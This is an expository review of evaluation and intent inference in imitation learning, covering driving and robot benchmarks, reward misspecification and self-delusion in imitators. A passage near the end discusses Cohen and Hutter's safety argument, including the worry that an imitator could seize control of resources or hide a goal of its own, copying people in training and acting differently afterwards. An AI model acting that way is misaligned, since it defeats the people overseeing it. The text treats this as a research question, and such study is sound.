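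The policies also drove for 30 seconds after the burn-in, in 1,000 runs. The VAE's policy matched the original driver's speed about as well as Burn-InfoGAIL's, so its code carried some information about driving style. But it was off the road 76% of the time, compared with 7% for Burn-InfoGAIL. The VAE had trained only on recordings, so it hadn't learned to recover from small errors.

### Scoring forecasts of people's paths

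Path forecasting separates prediction from control, since the program only has to predict where someone will go. *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) used a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) that had a latent code with 25 categories. Its forecasts used only the prior over this code, which depended on the person's past movement and on anyone nearby.

On ETH and UCY, the model observed each pedestrian for 3.2 seconds and predicted the next 4.8, with each of the five sets held out in turn. On average, its most likely path had an ADE of 0.38 metres and an FDE of 0.93 metres. When only the best of K sampled paths was scored, the errors fell to 0.19 and 0.41 metres. This improvement comes from allowing more guesses, so best-of-K errors can't be compared with errors for a single prediction. The bug in the early code may also have made the reported errors too low.

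Salzmann and colleagues also estimated log-loss by drawing 2,000 paths and fitting a smooth density to them. A second version of the model predicted velocities as controls and calculated positions from them during training. It had a slightly worse best-of-K ADE (0.21 against 0.19 metres) but a better log-loss (−1.14 against −0.74), so which version looks better depends on the score. The supplement to *Trajectron++* warns that averaging displacement errors discards the probability information that a generative model provides. Even so, according to *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving*, most new methods relied on ADE and FDE or their best-of-K versions.

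### What driving benchmarks measure now

Displacement error worked badly for self-driving cars. On nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the displacement error of the best systems of its time, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Most of the recorded drivers kept moving as they had been, so the network could predict their paths by extrapolating the car's motion, without any information about the road or other traffic.

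This is open-loop testing, which scores a plan without carrying it out and letting the model respond to the results. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, drops the distance to the human driver's path and simulates each four-second plan instead. Its basic score is

no collision × on the road × (5 × safe time gap + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12.

A plan that causes a collision scores zero. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. But the other cars follow their recorded paths regardless of the plan. Also, as *LaWanle* (2026) points out, the model never receives a camera view resulting from its own plan.

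In closed-loop testing, the model controls the car, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. Bench2Drive runs such tests on 220 short simulated routes. The score for each route is the share completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Other recent benchmarks rebuild scenes from real driving logs and generate each camera view from the car's current position.

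Wang and colleagues compared published results from the two kinds of test using rank correlation, which is +1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across eight systems, the correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores was 0.90. One exception was SafeDrive, a cautious system that ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, probably because Bench2Drive penalises driving too slowly. Displacement error was a poor guide to Bench2Drive score. Across seven systems, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between the two, though the figures they list give −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

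Displacement error can sometimes indicate how well a system drives. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which covers more varied driving than nuScenes, the system with the highest displacement error also drove worst, although the system with the lowest error didn't drive best. It also matters which predicted quantity the error is measured on. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) converted predicted steering, throttle and braking into the path the car would follow. Errors in that path tracked closed-loop success better than errors in the separate controls.

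NAVSIM's basic score gives equal credit for passing safely on the left or the right, so a high score is weak evidence that the system inferred what the human driver intended.

### Why low held-out error can go with failure

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found the same gap between prediction and performance. They collected demonstrations from people of varying skill and tested policies repeatedly during training. The saved policy with the lowest held-out loss and the last saved policy each had success rates 10% to 100% below that of the best saved policy. Some of that gap may be luck, because they picked the best policy from many noisy estimates, each based on 50 rollouts.

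The scoring rule can rank a bad policy above a good one. In the yard, the policy that steers into the obstacle still has the lower squared error on held-out drivers, at 400, compared with 800 for a policy that correctly samples left and right equally often.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared policies' error on held-out demonstrations with their success on a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. It evaluated 82 saved policies of four types, including ACT and a diffusion policy, using 25 held-out demonstrations and 930 rollouts. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower held-out error tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. The diffusion policy had the lowest error of all but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

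In 96% of its rollouts, the diffusion policy never moved the arm. The demonstrations began with a pause before the person moved, and the correct prediction during that pause was to stay still. A policy that never moves gets those moments right, and testing on held-out demonstrations can't detect the problem because the person always moved eventually. When Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, but the held-out scores did not reflect the improvement.

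The reversed ranking is partly due to how Cowling measured error. The score covered the next 24 steps for the diffusion policy and 100 for ACT, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. But two other policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, were both scored over 50 steps and had almost equal errors, yet they succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, they succeeded in 71% and 73%. These results come from one task on one arm. The rollouts took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations, which may have made it harder for some policies to start moving.

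Cowling also found that the diffusion policy's training loss on held-out data rose several-fold during training, while the error of its final actions fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network removes noise at every noise level, not how good the finished action is. Stopping training when the held-out loss was lowest would have been far too early.

Averaging error over a whole demonstration can also hide errors at the moments that matter. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a gripper must grasp a bottle precisely but can carry it along many paths, so harmless differences in path dominate the average error. They had an AI agent mark the critical parts of each recording, such as grasping and inserting, and scored only those. They also allowed small differences in timing and processed the predicted actions as the robot would when running.

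Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation with success was −0.61 for ordinary error and −0.87 for the new score, where −1 would be ideal. Among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the correlation was −0.70 for the new score but +0.90 for ordinary error, meaning that policies with higher error tended to succeed more. Five policies is a small sample for this comparison.

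Averaging scores over a whole recording can hide differences between models' intent predictions. If a demonstrator takes 500 steps to cross a yard and two models differ only at the step where the demonstrator swerves, with log-losses of 0.69 and 0.33, their average losses differ by less than 0.001. Scoring that step alone would show the full difference.

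## Does accurate prediction show that the inferred intent is right?

A model can predict held-out demonstrations well and still be wrong about the demonstrator's intent. Intent here means what the person wants, which is a preference or, more generally, a reward function. Two intents may predict the same actions. For example, a driver may pass on the left to take the shorter route or to avoid a puddle. The wrong intent can even predict better than the right one.

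### Steinhardt's argument

Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, explains how this happens. The argument has four steps:

1. Training selects the settings that best predict what the recordings contain, such as actions.
2. Intent isn't in the recordings, so training shapes it only through the actions it helps to predict.
3. If some setting of the model matches the process that produced the data, enough data will lead training to that setting, under some technical conditions. The inferred intents will then be right too.
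4. If no setting matches, the model is mis-specified. Training still returns the best available predictor, but the intent in that predictor need not be what the person wanted.

More data doesn't help with the last step. Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. If the curve is y = x², the best line for evenly spread points between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, and the best line between 2 and 3 has a slope of 5. More points would make each slope more precise, but neither line would predict well outside its range. This problem is different from overfitting, which comes from having too little data for a flexible model.

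A person's preference may well have a true value, unlike the slope of a line fitted to a curve. The inferred value can therefore be wrong, even if the variable is labelled "the preference".

Steinhardt's main example is an analyst who infers preferences from the drinks people buy. People like cold drinks more on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. Suppose half the days are warm, and one customer chooses a cold drink 90% of the time on warm days and 10% of the time on cool days. A model given only the drinks and their usual prices fits a rate of 50%, so the customer looks indifferent despite having a strong preference every day that changes with the weather.

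Now suppose the data also show when cold drinks were discounted. The shop discounted them on 80% of warm days and 20% of cool days, but this customer ignores discounts. The customer still chooses a cold drink on 74% of discount days and 26% of other days, so the model infers that discounts attract the customer. This mistaken inference improves the model's score on the ordinary test, reducing its log-loss on held-out purchases from 0.69 to 0.57. If the shop then offers the discount on a cool day, the model predicts a 74% chance of a cold drink when the true chance is 10%.

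### Ninety-nine days of dull work

In a follow-up post, Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to inverse reinforcement learning. They imagine someone who does dull work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but only if it also correctly represents how the work leads to the goal. If the model with the right goal gets two days wrong, it is less accurate than the model with the wrong intent.

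Log-loss allows slightly more room for error. If the enjoyment model gives dull work a 99% chance every day, its total loss over the 100 days is 5.6. A goal model that gives the person's actual choice a 95% chance every day has a lower total loss, 5.1, but one that gives it a 94% chance has a higher one, 6.2.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that people who work towards a goal also work differently in detail from people who don't, so the right model should predict best once the data are fine-grained enough. They find this reasonable but not reassuring. They note that language models that treated text as a plain sequence predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical trees, although linguistic theory suggested the opposite. This is only an analogy, but it shows that a model with more of the right structure can predict less accurately.

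The available data make the problem worse because they are mostly short snapshots of many people. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening but never the exam. Several methods in earlier sections encode clips of a second or two, which would never include day 100.

### Alice's deadline

In Steinhardt and Evans's other case, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit on whichever day she does it, and finishing earns a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day she waits. A rational person would write the paper on day one or not at all, but Alice writes it on day nine.

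Hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which people divide the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, can explain this. If *k* = 1, the effort of writing is 1, and a reward of 2.5 arrives the day after the work, then writing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to Alice, ignoring the slight shrinkage. Writing tomorrow seems better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every morning and puts off the work until the last day, when the choice is between 0.25 and nothing, even though she values the result more than the effort.

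Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's choices. In the first, she plans rationally apart from softmax noise. The second also allows for hyperbolic discounting. After she had waited six days, the first model assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the work. When she finished on day nine, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very noisy. The second model never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

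### Inferring biases along with preferences

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences together with their beliefs, discount strength *k*, rationality coefficient λ, and whether they foresee their own temptations. Its program calculates how probable the observed actions are under each combination of these features, and from that a joint posterior over all of them.

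In one example, a walker can eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut chain. One walker takes the shortest route towards the café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Someone who just wanted a donut would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to the start. But the route makes sense for a walker who prefers the café from a distance and doesn't foresee how tempting a donut will be up close. A second walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids this donut shop, as someone who foresaw the temptation would. If the noodle shop on that route is closed, the second walker may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

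Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed and had chosen the café before rated temptation (giving in to it or avoiding it) as the best of four explanations. Another 71 people, without that background, wrote their own explanations, and the model agreed with them on the three most likely kinds. False beliefs and plain preferences, such as liking the second donut shop better, ranked above temptation.

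The third comparison used three outings. The walker ate donuts on two of them and took the longer route to the café on the third. A model that leaves out temptation infers a preference for donuts. The full model put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 0.59, and 54% of 50 people also judged that the walker preferred the café. This agreement is weak evidence, since 50 coin tosses could easily come out 54% heads. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the modeller assumes that high noise is less likely.

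The standard is human opinion, as with Baker and colleagues' animations, because the characters in the drawings had no real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as one of their priorities for further work.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate preference from irrationality

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which biases to allow. Inferring people's biases from their behaviour would be better, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this is impossible without further assumptions.

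Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner *p*, the possibly flawed procedure that turns the reward function into actions. A pair is compatible with the person if it produces exactly the person's policy. Every reward function has a compatible planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the person's policy anyway. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

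A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Here are four wrong explanations of a driver who avoids puddles:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the driver's policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The driver wants nothing |
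| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | The driver never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Every action is a mistake |
| Reverses the reward function, then plans as the driver does | The opposite of the true one | The driver loves puddles and plans backwards |

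The first three pairs are about as short as any compatible pair can be, because they need little more than the policy itself. The fourth is about as long as the true pair, because reversing two signs adds very little code. All four predict the driver's actions perfectly, so more data never changes their probabilities relative to one another or to the true pair.

The proof assumes a programming language in which steps like reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible pair is longer than the first three. They support this by pointing to how detailed human biases are. For example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sign reversal is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

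To choose between the pairs, a system needs an assumption about people, for example that they mostly plan towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them. Evans and colleagues' list of biases makes one of these assumptions, since it includes misinformed and easily tempted walkers but none who plan to avoid what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

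### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Even if we accept such an assumption and choose a planner, the planner will still be somewhat wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors three standard models can tolerate, given unlimited data.

Let *f* be the assumed model of the person's behaviour, *g* the process that actually produces it, and R* the true reward function. The learner observes the policy *g*(R*) and finds a reward function R′ such that *f*(R′) = *g*(R*). Skalse and Abate call *f* robust to *g* if R′ is always equivalent to R*. They also require that the learner would recover an equivalent reward function if *f* were correct, and that *f* can produce every policy that *g* can. "Equivalent" can mean that both reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the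 same order.

A model that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any error. The softmax model correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Many kinds of careless behaviour meet this condition, but Alice's doesn't, because her best action is to write on day one and she usually waits. For the full ranking of policies, the softmax model is robust only to a wrong λ, and the third model, maximum causal entropy, is robust only to a wrong weight on the randomness it assumes people value in their actions.

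None of the three tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of how actions change the world. But this standard treats a tiny error the same as a huge one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. Under the softmax model, the inferred reward function is guaranteed to be within a given distance of the true one only if the person always behaves like a softmax planner whose reward function is also within that distance of the true one.

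Even a slightly wrong discount rate can break this condition. Suppose the learner assumes a rate of 0.98 and has a reward function that fits the recordings. We can assign any number Φ(*s*) to each place *s* and add 0.98Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. The new reward function fits equally well, because the additions cancel over a whole route, apart from a constant that depends on the starting place. But if the person's true rate is 0.99, the additions no longer cancel, and they act like an extra reward of −0.01Φ(*s*′) for each arrival at *s*′. If Φ is 1,000 for one harmless corner of the yard and zero elsewhere, the new reward function in effect penalises each visit to that corner by 10.

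Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is very large on their scale. A prior could make extreme reward functions improbable. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one is still among them.

They also prove that a small change in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. For example, suppose one driver prefers A by 0.01 and another prefers B by 0.01. With λ = 1, the first chooses A 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Their behaviour is almost identical, but they rank the destinations in opposite orders, so the distance between their reward functions is the largest possible. Each driver would lose little if we inferred the other's preference, so this example is less worrying than the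 one with the discount rate.

### A more hopeful result

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that, when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations there could be a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but has a very different reward function from the one inferred. This is true even if every recorded action was the one the demonstrator was most likely to take.

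Their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in a very narrow range around each recorded action. A driver who steered at 18.3 degrees would have to be especially drawn to 18.3 but not to 18.2 or 18.4. Hong and colleagues think such adversarial biases are unlikely in practice, which seems right.

They then prove that, under stronger assumptions, a better model of the person does guarantee a smaller limit on the error. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ′ for the inferred ones, then on average

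‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour).

With c = 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.01, for example, the average squared error is at most 0.04. The proof assumes that a single parameter setting best fits the demonstrator's behaviour. It also assumes strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters, is a single hill with curvature of at least c everywhere. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further can't switch them back. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

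In the experiments, simulated demonstrators overestimated their control over events, undervalued the future, misjudged the power of an engine or were still learning the task. In general, the closer the assumed model was to the demonstrator, the smaller the error in the inferred reward. Ten people also played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate recordings of these games and treated it as the true human policy. As they mixed more of it into the assumed model, the estimate of the pad's location improved.

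Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity normally holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

The experiments are also limited because the unknown intent was always a single number, either the reward for reaching a goal or the position of the pad. A misjudgement of gravity can shift the estimated position, but it can't make the learner infer a different kind of goal. The guarantee can also be too loose to use. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.98, Hong and colleagues' formula limits the KL divergence to 400 nats, which is more than two such policies could differ by. Their result is encouraging when the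 modeller already knows what kind of thing the person wants and needs only to estimate how much or where, but it helps much less when the kind of intent is unknown.

### Would a richer model solve the problem?

A reader commenting on Steinhardt's post argued that a capable system faced with an obvious curve would abandon a straight-line model and try other kinds until it found one that appeared well specified.

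This works for the drinks, because a system that detected unexplained variation in sales could search for its cause and add temperature to the model. It also worked for Alice, whose delay was better explained once the model allowed for hyperbolic discounting. In both cases the simpler model fitted the data noticeably worse, and that was a reason to look for a better one.

The four wrong explanations of the driver provide no such reason, because they all fit perfectly. A model that included every possible planner would be well specified, since it would contain the true pair, but it would also contain all the false ones. The technical conditions in the third step of Steinhardt's argument must rule this out. A richer model can therefore replace misspecification with ambiguity, which is an improvement only if the system reports the ambiguity.

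### Can some values be inferred from others?

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people's values are much more predictable than a long list of likes and dislikes would suggest. Most people have never shown by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but anyone can infer it from the value they place on their health.

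In this account, an outcome's value to a person is its value in itself plus the value of its effects on other outcomes they care about. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −10 and believes a vaccination would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 to her, even if she places no value on the injection itself. If she gets vaccinated, that is evidence that she wants to avoid the flu. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

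This would help with the 99 days of dull work, because it gives the system a way to represent work that someone values only for its result. But it assumes that the system inferred the first values correctly. If Miriam got vaccinated because her employer required it, the inference about the flu is unfounded, and so is anything the system infers from it. The structure also doesn't rule out the driver who plans backwards, because the equations still hold if every value in the formula changes sign.

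Structure makes a wrongly inferred intent easier to detect, because it leads to predictions about many more situations. If the system concludes that Miriam fears the flu, it should also expect her to avoid a coughing colleague, and someone can check whether she does.

### Does an imitator need to know the intent?

If the goal is only to copy behaviour, the true intent may not matter. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong reward function is then acceptable in inverse reinforcement learning, as long as it helps the system imitate.

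In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter base a safety argument on copying behaviour. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and an AI system that took total control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

One of the six counter-arguments Cohen and Hutter discuss is that an imitator might infer the wrong intent. "Achieve X by the best possible means" may be a simpler description than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first from data that fit both. The best possible means could include seizing control of everything useful. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data don't fit the first description, because no person has ever pursued a goal that way. An imitator that acted like a person in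 most contexts and like a perfect optimiser in a few would also need a more complicated model of the data.

Another counter-argument is that an imitator could contain a process with its own goal, which copies people during training and acts differently afterwards. Accurate predictions in training would then reveal nothing about that goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a process would have little reason to believe in a world beyond the current computation, and that further training would probably gradually remove it. They are less confident in the second point because it depends on how future networks are built.

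Their argument is about extinction, and an imitator can avoid causing extinction without understanding the person it imitates. A perfect imitator of Alice would put off her paper until day nine, which wouldn't help her if she wanted to finish early. The argument also relies on the imitation staying accurate in the situations where the system acts, and when the situation changes, even a pure imitator needs the right intent to stay accurate. If someone opens a shortcut to the goal in the 99-day example, a system that inferred that the person enjoys dull work will keep working, while the person would take the shortcut.

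### Testing predictions in changed situations

Steinhardt proposes testing whether an inferred intent predicts behaviour across many situations that could have occurred, not just those similar to the training data. To pass, the inferred intent must correctly capture every part of the person's preferences that would change what they do in any of those situations. Steinhardt calls this counterfactual reasoning and admits that it is unclear how to train for it, since we rarely have data on what people would have done in situations that didn't happen.

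With demonstrations, an experimenter can create some of them. For the cases in this section, useful changes might be:

| Case | Change | Prediction from the wrong intent | Prediction from the right intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold drinks | Offer the discount on randomly chosen days | The customer buys more cold drinks on discount days | The discount makes no difference |
| Dull work | Open a shortcut to the goal | The person carries on with the work | The person takes the shortcut |
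| Alice's paper | Move the deadline to day three | Alice never writes the paper | Alice writes it on day three |

In the yard, a driver who always passes on the left may want the short way, dislike puddles or be following a habit. A test could go as follows:

1. Record the driver in the ordinary yard, infer a probability for each intent, and freeze those probabilities.
2. Move the puddle to the left side, and write down which side each intent predicts.
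3. Record the same driver in the changed yard. A different driver might have a different intent.
4. Score only the prediction at the moment of choice.
5. Put the puddle back, make the right-hand route shorter, and repeat.

Suppose the three intents start out equally likely, and each gives its predicted side a probability of 0.9. If the driver switches to the right when the puddle moves, the probability of "dislikes puddles" rises from 0.33 to 0.82. If the driver then stays on the left when the right-hand route becomes shorter, it rises to 0.89. Held-out recordings of the original yard would have left the probability at 0.33.

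The changes have to make the candidate intents lead to different behavior. Repainting the obstacle would produce a new situation but wouldn't distinguish between any of these three intents. Someone therefore has to think of the alternative intents first, and the test can't detect a motive that would affect behavior only under a change nobody made.

Some wrong inferences about intent would still predict behaviour correctly in every test. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations. But he may not value it at all, and a helpful system shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments.

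Steinhardt and Evans think people recognise such cases from their experience of addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption. As a partial solution, they mention giving more weight to the choices people make after taking time to think, consulting experts or trying out the options. For Bob, that might mean asking him about smoking after a month without cigarettes. The system would still be predicting behaviour, but someone would first have to decide that Bob's choice then is better evidence of what he wants than his everyday behaviour.

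## What goes wrong when an imitator acts before it knows the intent?

Once a model acts for itself, its own actions become part of the history it uses to infer the intent. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting error self-delusion. A model trained to predict an expert who knows the intent will guess what the expert would do, act on the guess, and then treat that action as evidence that the guess was right.

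In this section, intent (*z*) means whatever guided the demonstrator but is missing from the recordings. It can be a goal, such as a destination, or something the demonstrator knew, such as which road was icy.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues use an example with two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. We record many rounds, leave out what the expert knew, and train a model to predict the recordings.

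The model predicts well when the expert is acting. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts that the prize will be there, because the expert found the prize in every recording.

To choose a box, the model samples from its 50–50 prediction, picks box 1 and adds that choice to the history. The history now looks exactly as it would if the expert had opened box 1, so the model predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the true chance is one half. It would have made the same error about box 2 if it had picked that box.

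*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more practical example. Drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice that a car's cameras can't detect. A self-driving car that imitates them without the forecast may happen to drive fast, then infer from its own speed that there is no ice.

Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can make the same mistake, because they continue text that includes their own earlier sentences. In their imagined example, a restaurant chatbot says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, but each time it returns to cheeseburgers at the next question.

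### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose someone takes action *a* and the result is *o*. For a spectator, Bayes' rule gives

P(z | a, o) ∝ P(z) P(a | z) P(o | z, a).

The factor P(a | z) is the probability that an expert with intent *z* would take this action. It belongs in the formula when the expert acted, because the expert knew *z*. An imitator that acted without knowing *z* would have made the same choice whatever *z* was, so its choice is no evidence about *z*. The correct formula leaves that factor out:

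P(z | do(a), o) ∝ P(z) P(o | z, a).

The notation do(a) comes from causal inference and means that something other than the expert's usual reasons determined the action. The first formula conditions on the action, and the second treats it as an intervention. Both count the result as evidence, but under the second, the imitator learns nothing from the fact that it took the action. In the prize example, the second formula keeps the probability at 50% for each box until one is open.

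Choosing the right formula requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box made the prize appear inside it, conditioning would give the correct answer, but the recordings would look the same either way.

### One pull of a five-armed bandit

The error also occurs when experts make mistakes and results are partly random. Ortega and colleagues use the example of a bandit, a gambling machine, with five arms, and Vuorio and colleagues repeat it. The right arm pays out with probability 3/4 and each of the others with probability 1/4. The expert knows which arm is right and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time.

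The imitator starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the right one. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

| | If arm 3 is right | If one particular other arm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the expert would pull arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance that arm 3 pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product of all three | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Product without the expert's choice | 0.05 | 0.15 |
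| Posterior from conditioning | 33% | 17% |
| Posterior from intervening | 7.7% | 23% |

The naive imitator becomes more confident in an arm after it fails, because it treats its own pull as if an expert had made it. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when arm 3 is right as when it is wrong, while a failure is only three times as likely when arm 3 is wrong as when it is right. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds on arm 3 relative to any other arm. After five failures in a row, the naive imitator gives arm 3 a probability of 89%, when the correct figure is 0.1%.

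Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each formula. With conditioning, the imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. With intervening, it chose the right arm for at least eight of the last ten pulls in every run.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call this repetition "latching" and note that engineers had already reported it in the steering, braking and acceleration of cloned driving policies. They varied the expert's error rate and the reliability of the feedback in a similar bandit problem, and found that a small change in either could make an imitator that had matched the expert repeat its first arm indefinitely. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

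Conditioning worked over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. A careless expert's choices are weaker evidence of which arm is right, so wrongly counting the imitator's own choices as evidence does less harm. The delusion is also small when the results quickly reveal the intent, and it is worst when the expert is very consistent and the results are noisy.

### When counting one's own actions is harmless

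In the bandit, *z* affects both the expert's choices and the payouts, but in the yard, the side a driver means to pass on affects only the steering. The cart responds to the wheel the same way whatever the driver intends, so P(o | z, a) is the same for every *z* and intervening never changes the prior. An imitator that sampled a new action from that prior at every step would keep switching sides, like the earlier three-button policy.

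Conditioning works better here. The imitator starts to the left in half its runs, treats that as a sign that it is imitating a driver who passes on the left, and continues left. The probability of its whole sequence of actions is

p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × …

This is also the probability of that sequence among the demonstrators, so the imitator's runs divide between left and right in the same proportions as theirs. If the aim is to reproduce the range of demonstrators, counting its own actions as evidence is harmless, because there is no particular driver whose intent it could get wrong. It also keeps the imitator's behaviour consistent.

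An imitator should not count its own actions as evidence of intent if the aim is to serve one person's present wish. Suppose a passenger wants to go to A or B, and the car starts with even odds on each. It guesses A and makes three moves, each of which a demonstrator would make with probability 0.8 when heading to A and 0.2 when heading to B. If the car counts those moves as evidence, its odds on A rise to 64 to 1. The passenger then says something that is nine times as likely from a person who wants B as from one who wants A. The car still gives A a probability of 88%, when the correct figure, based only on what the passenger said, is 10%.

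An imitator can mistake the effects of its own actions for evidence of intent, even if its program never explicitly counts those actions as evidence. Jain and Argall's shared-control robot arm treats its hand's distance from each object as evidence of the user's goal, but it also helps move the hand towards the goal it rates most likely. Some of the evidence for that goal can therefore come from the arm's own assistance.

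### Asking the expert during training

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that avoids the delusion, which they call counterfactual teaching. In each training run:

1. The program draws a value of *z* and shows it to the expert but not to the imitator.
2. The imitator predicts the expert's action, then samples its own action from that prediction.
3. The imitator's action takes effect, and the result goes into the history.
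4. The expert says what they would have done, and the imitator's loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to that answer.

During training, the imitator's actions depend on *z* only through results it has already seen. In the bandit, the network therefore learns that the payouts help predict the expert's next answer and that its own pulls do not.

This resembles DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which an expert labels the situations an imitator gets into. DAgger was originally meant to help the imitator cope with unfamiliar situations. That problem matters less as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert, but self-delusion remains however good the predictions are.

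The method needs an expert who knows *z* and can answer throughout training. Fixed recordings can't replace that expert. If the imitator's first action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Another recording may start with the imitator's action, but the expert in that recording may have had a different intent. Even a dataset of every possible sequence would have this problem, so learning from recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden intent.

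### Practising in the environment

Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid the queries if the imitator can practise. Its training then includes its own early guesses, as in adversarial imitation, so it can learn to recover from them.

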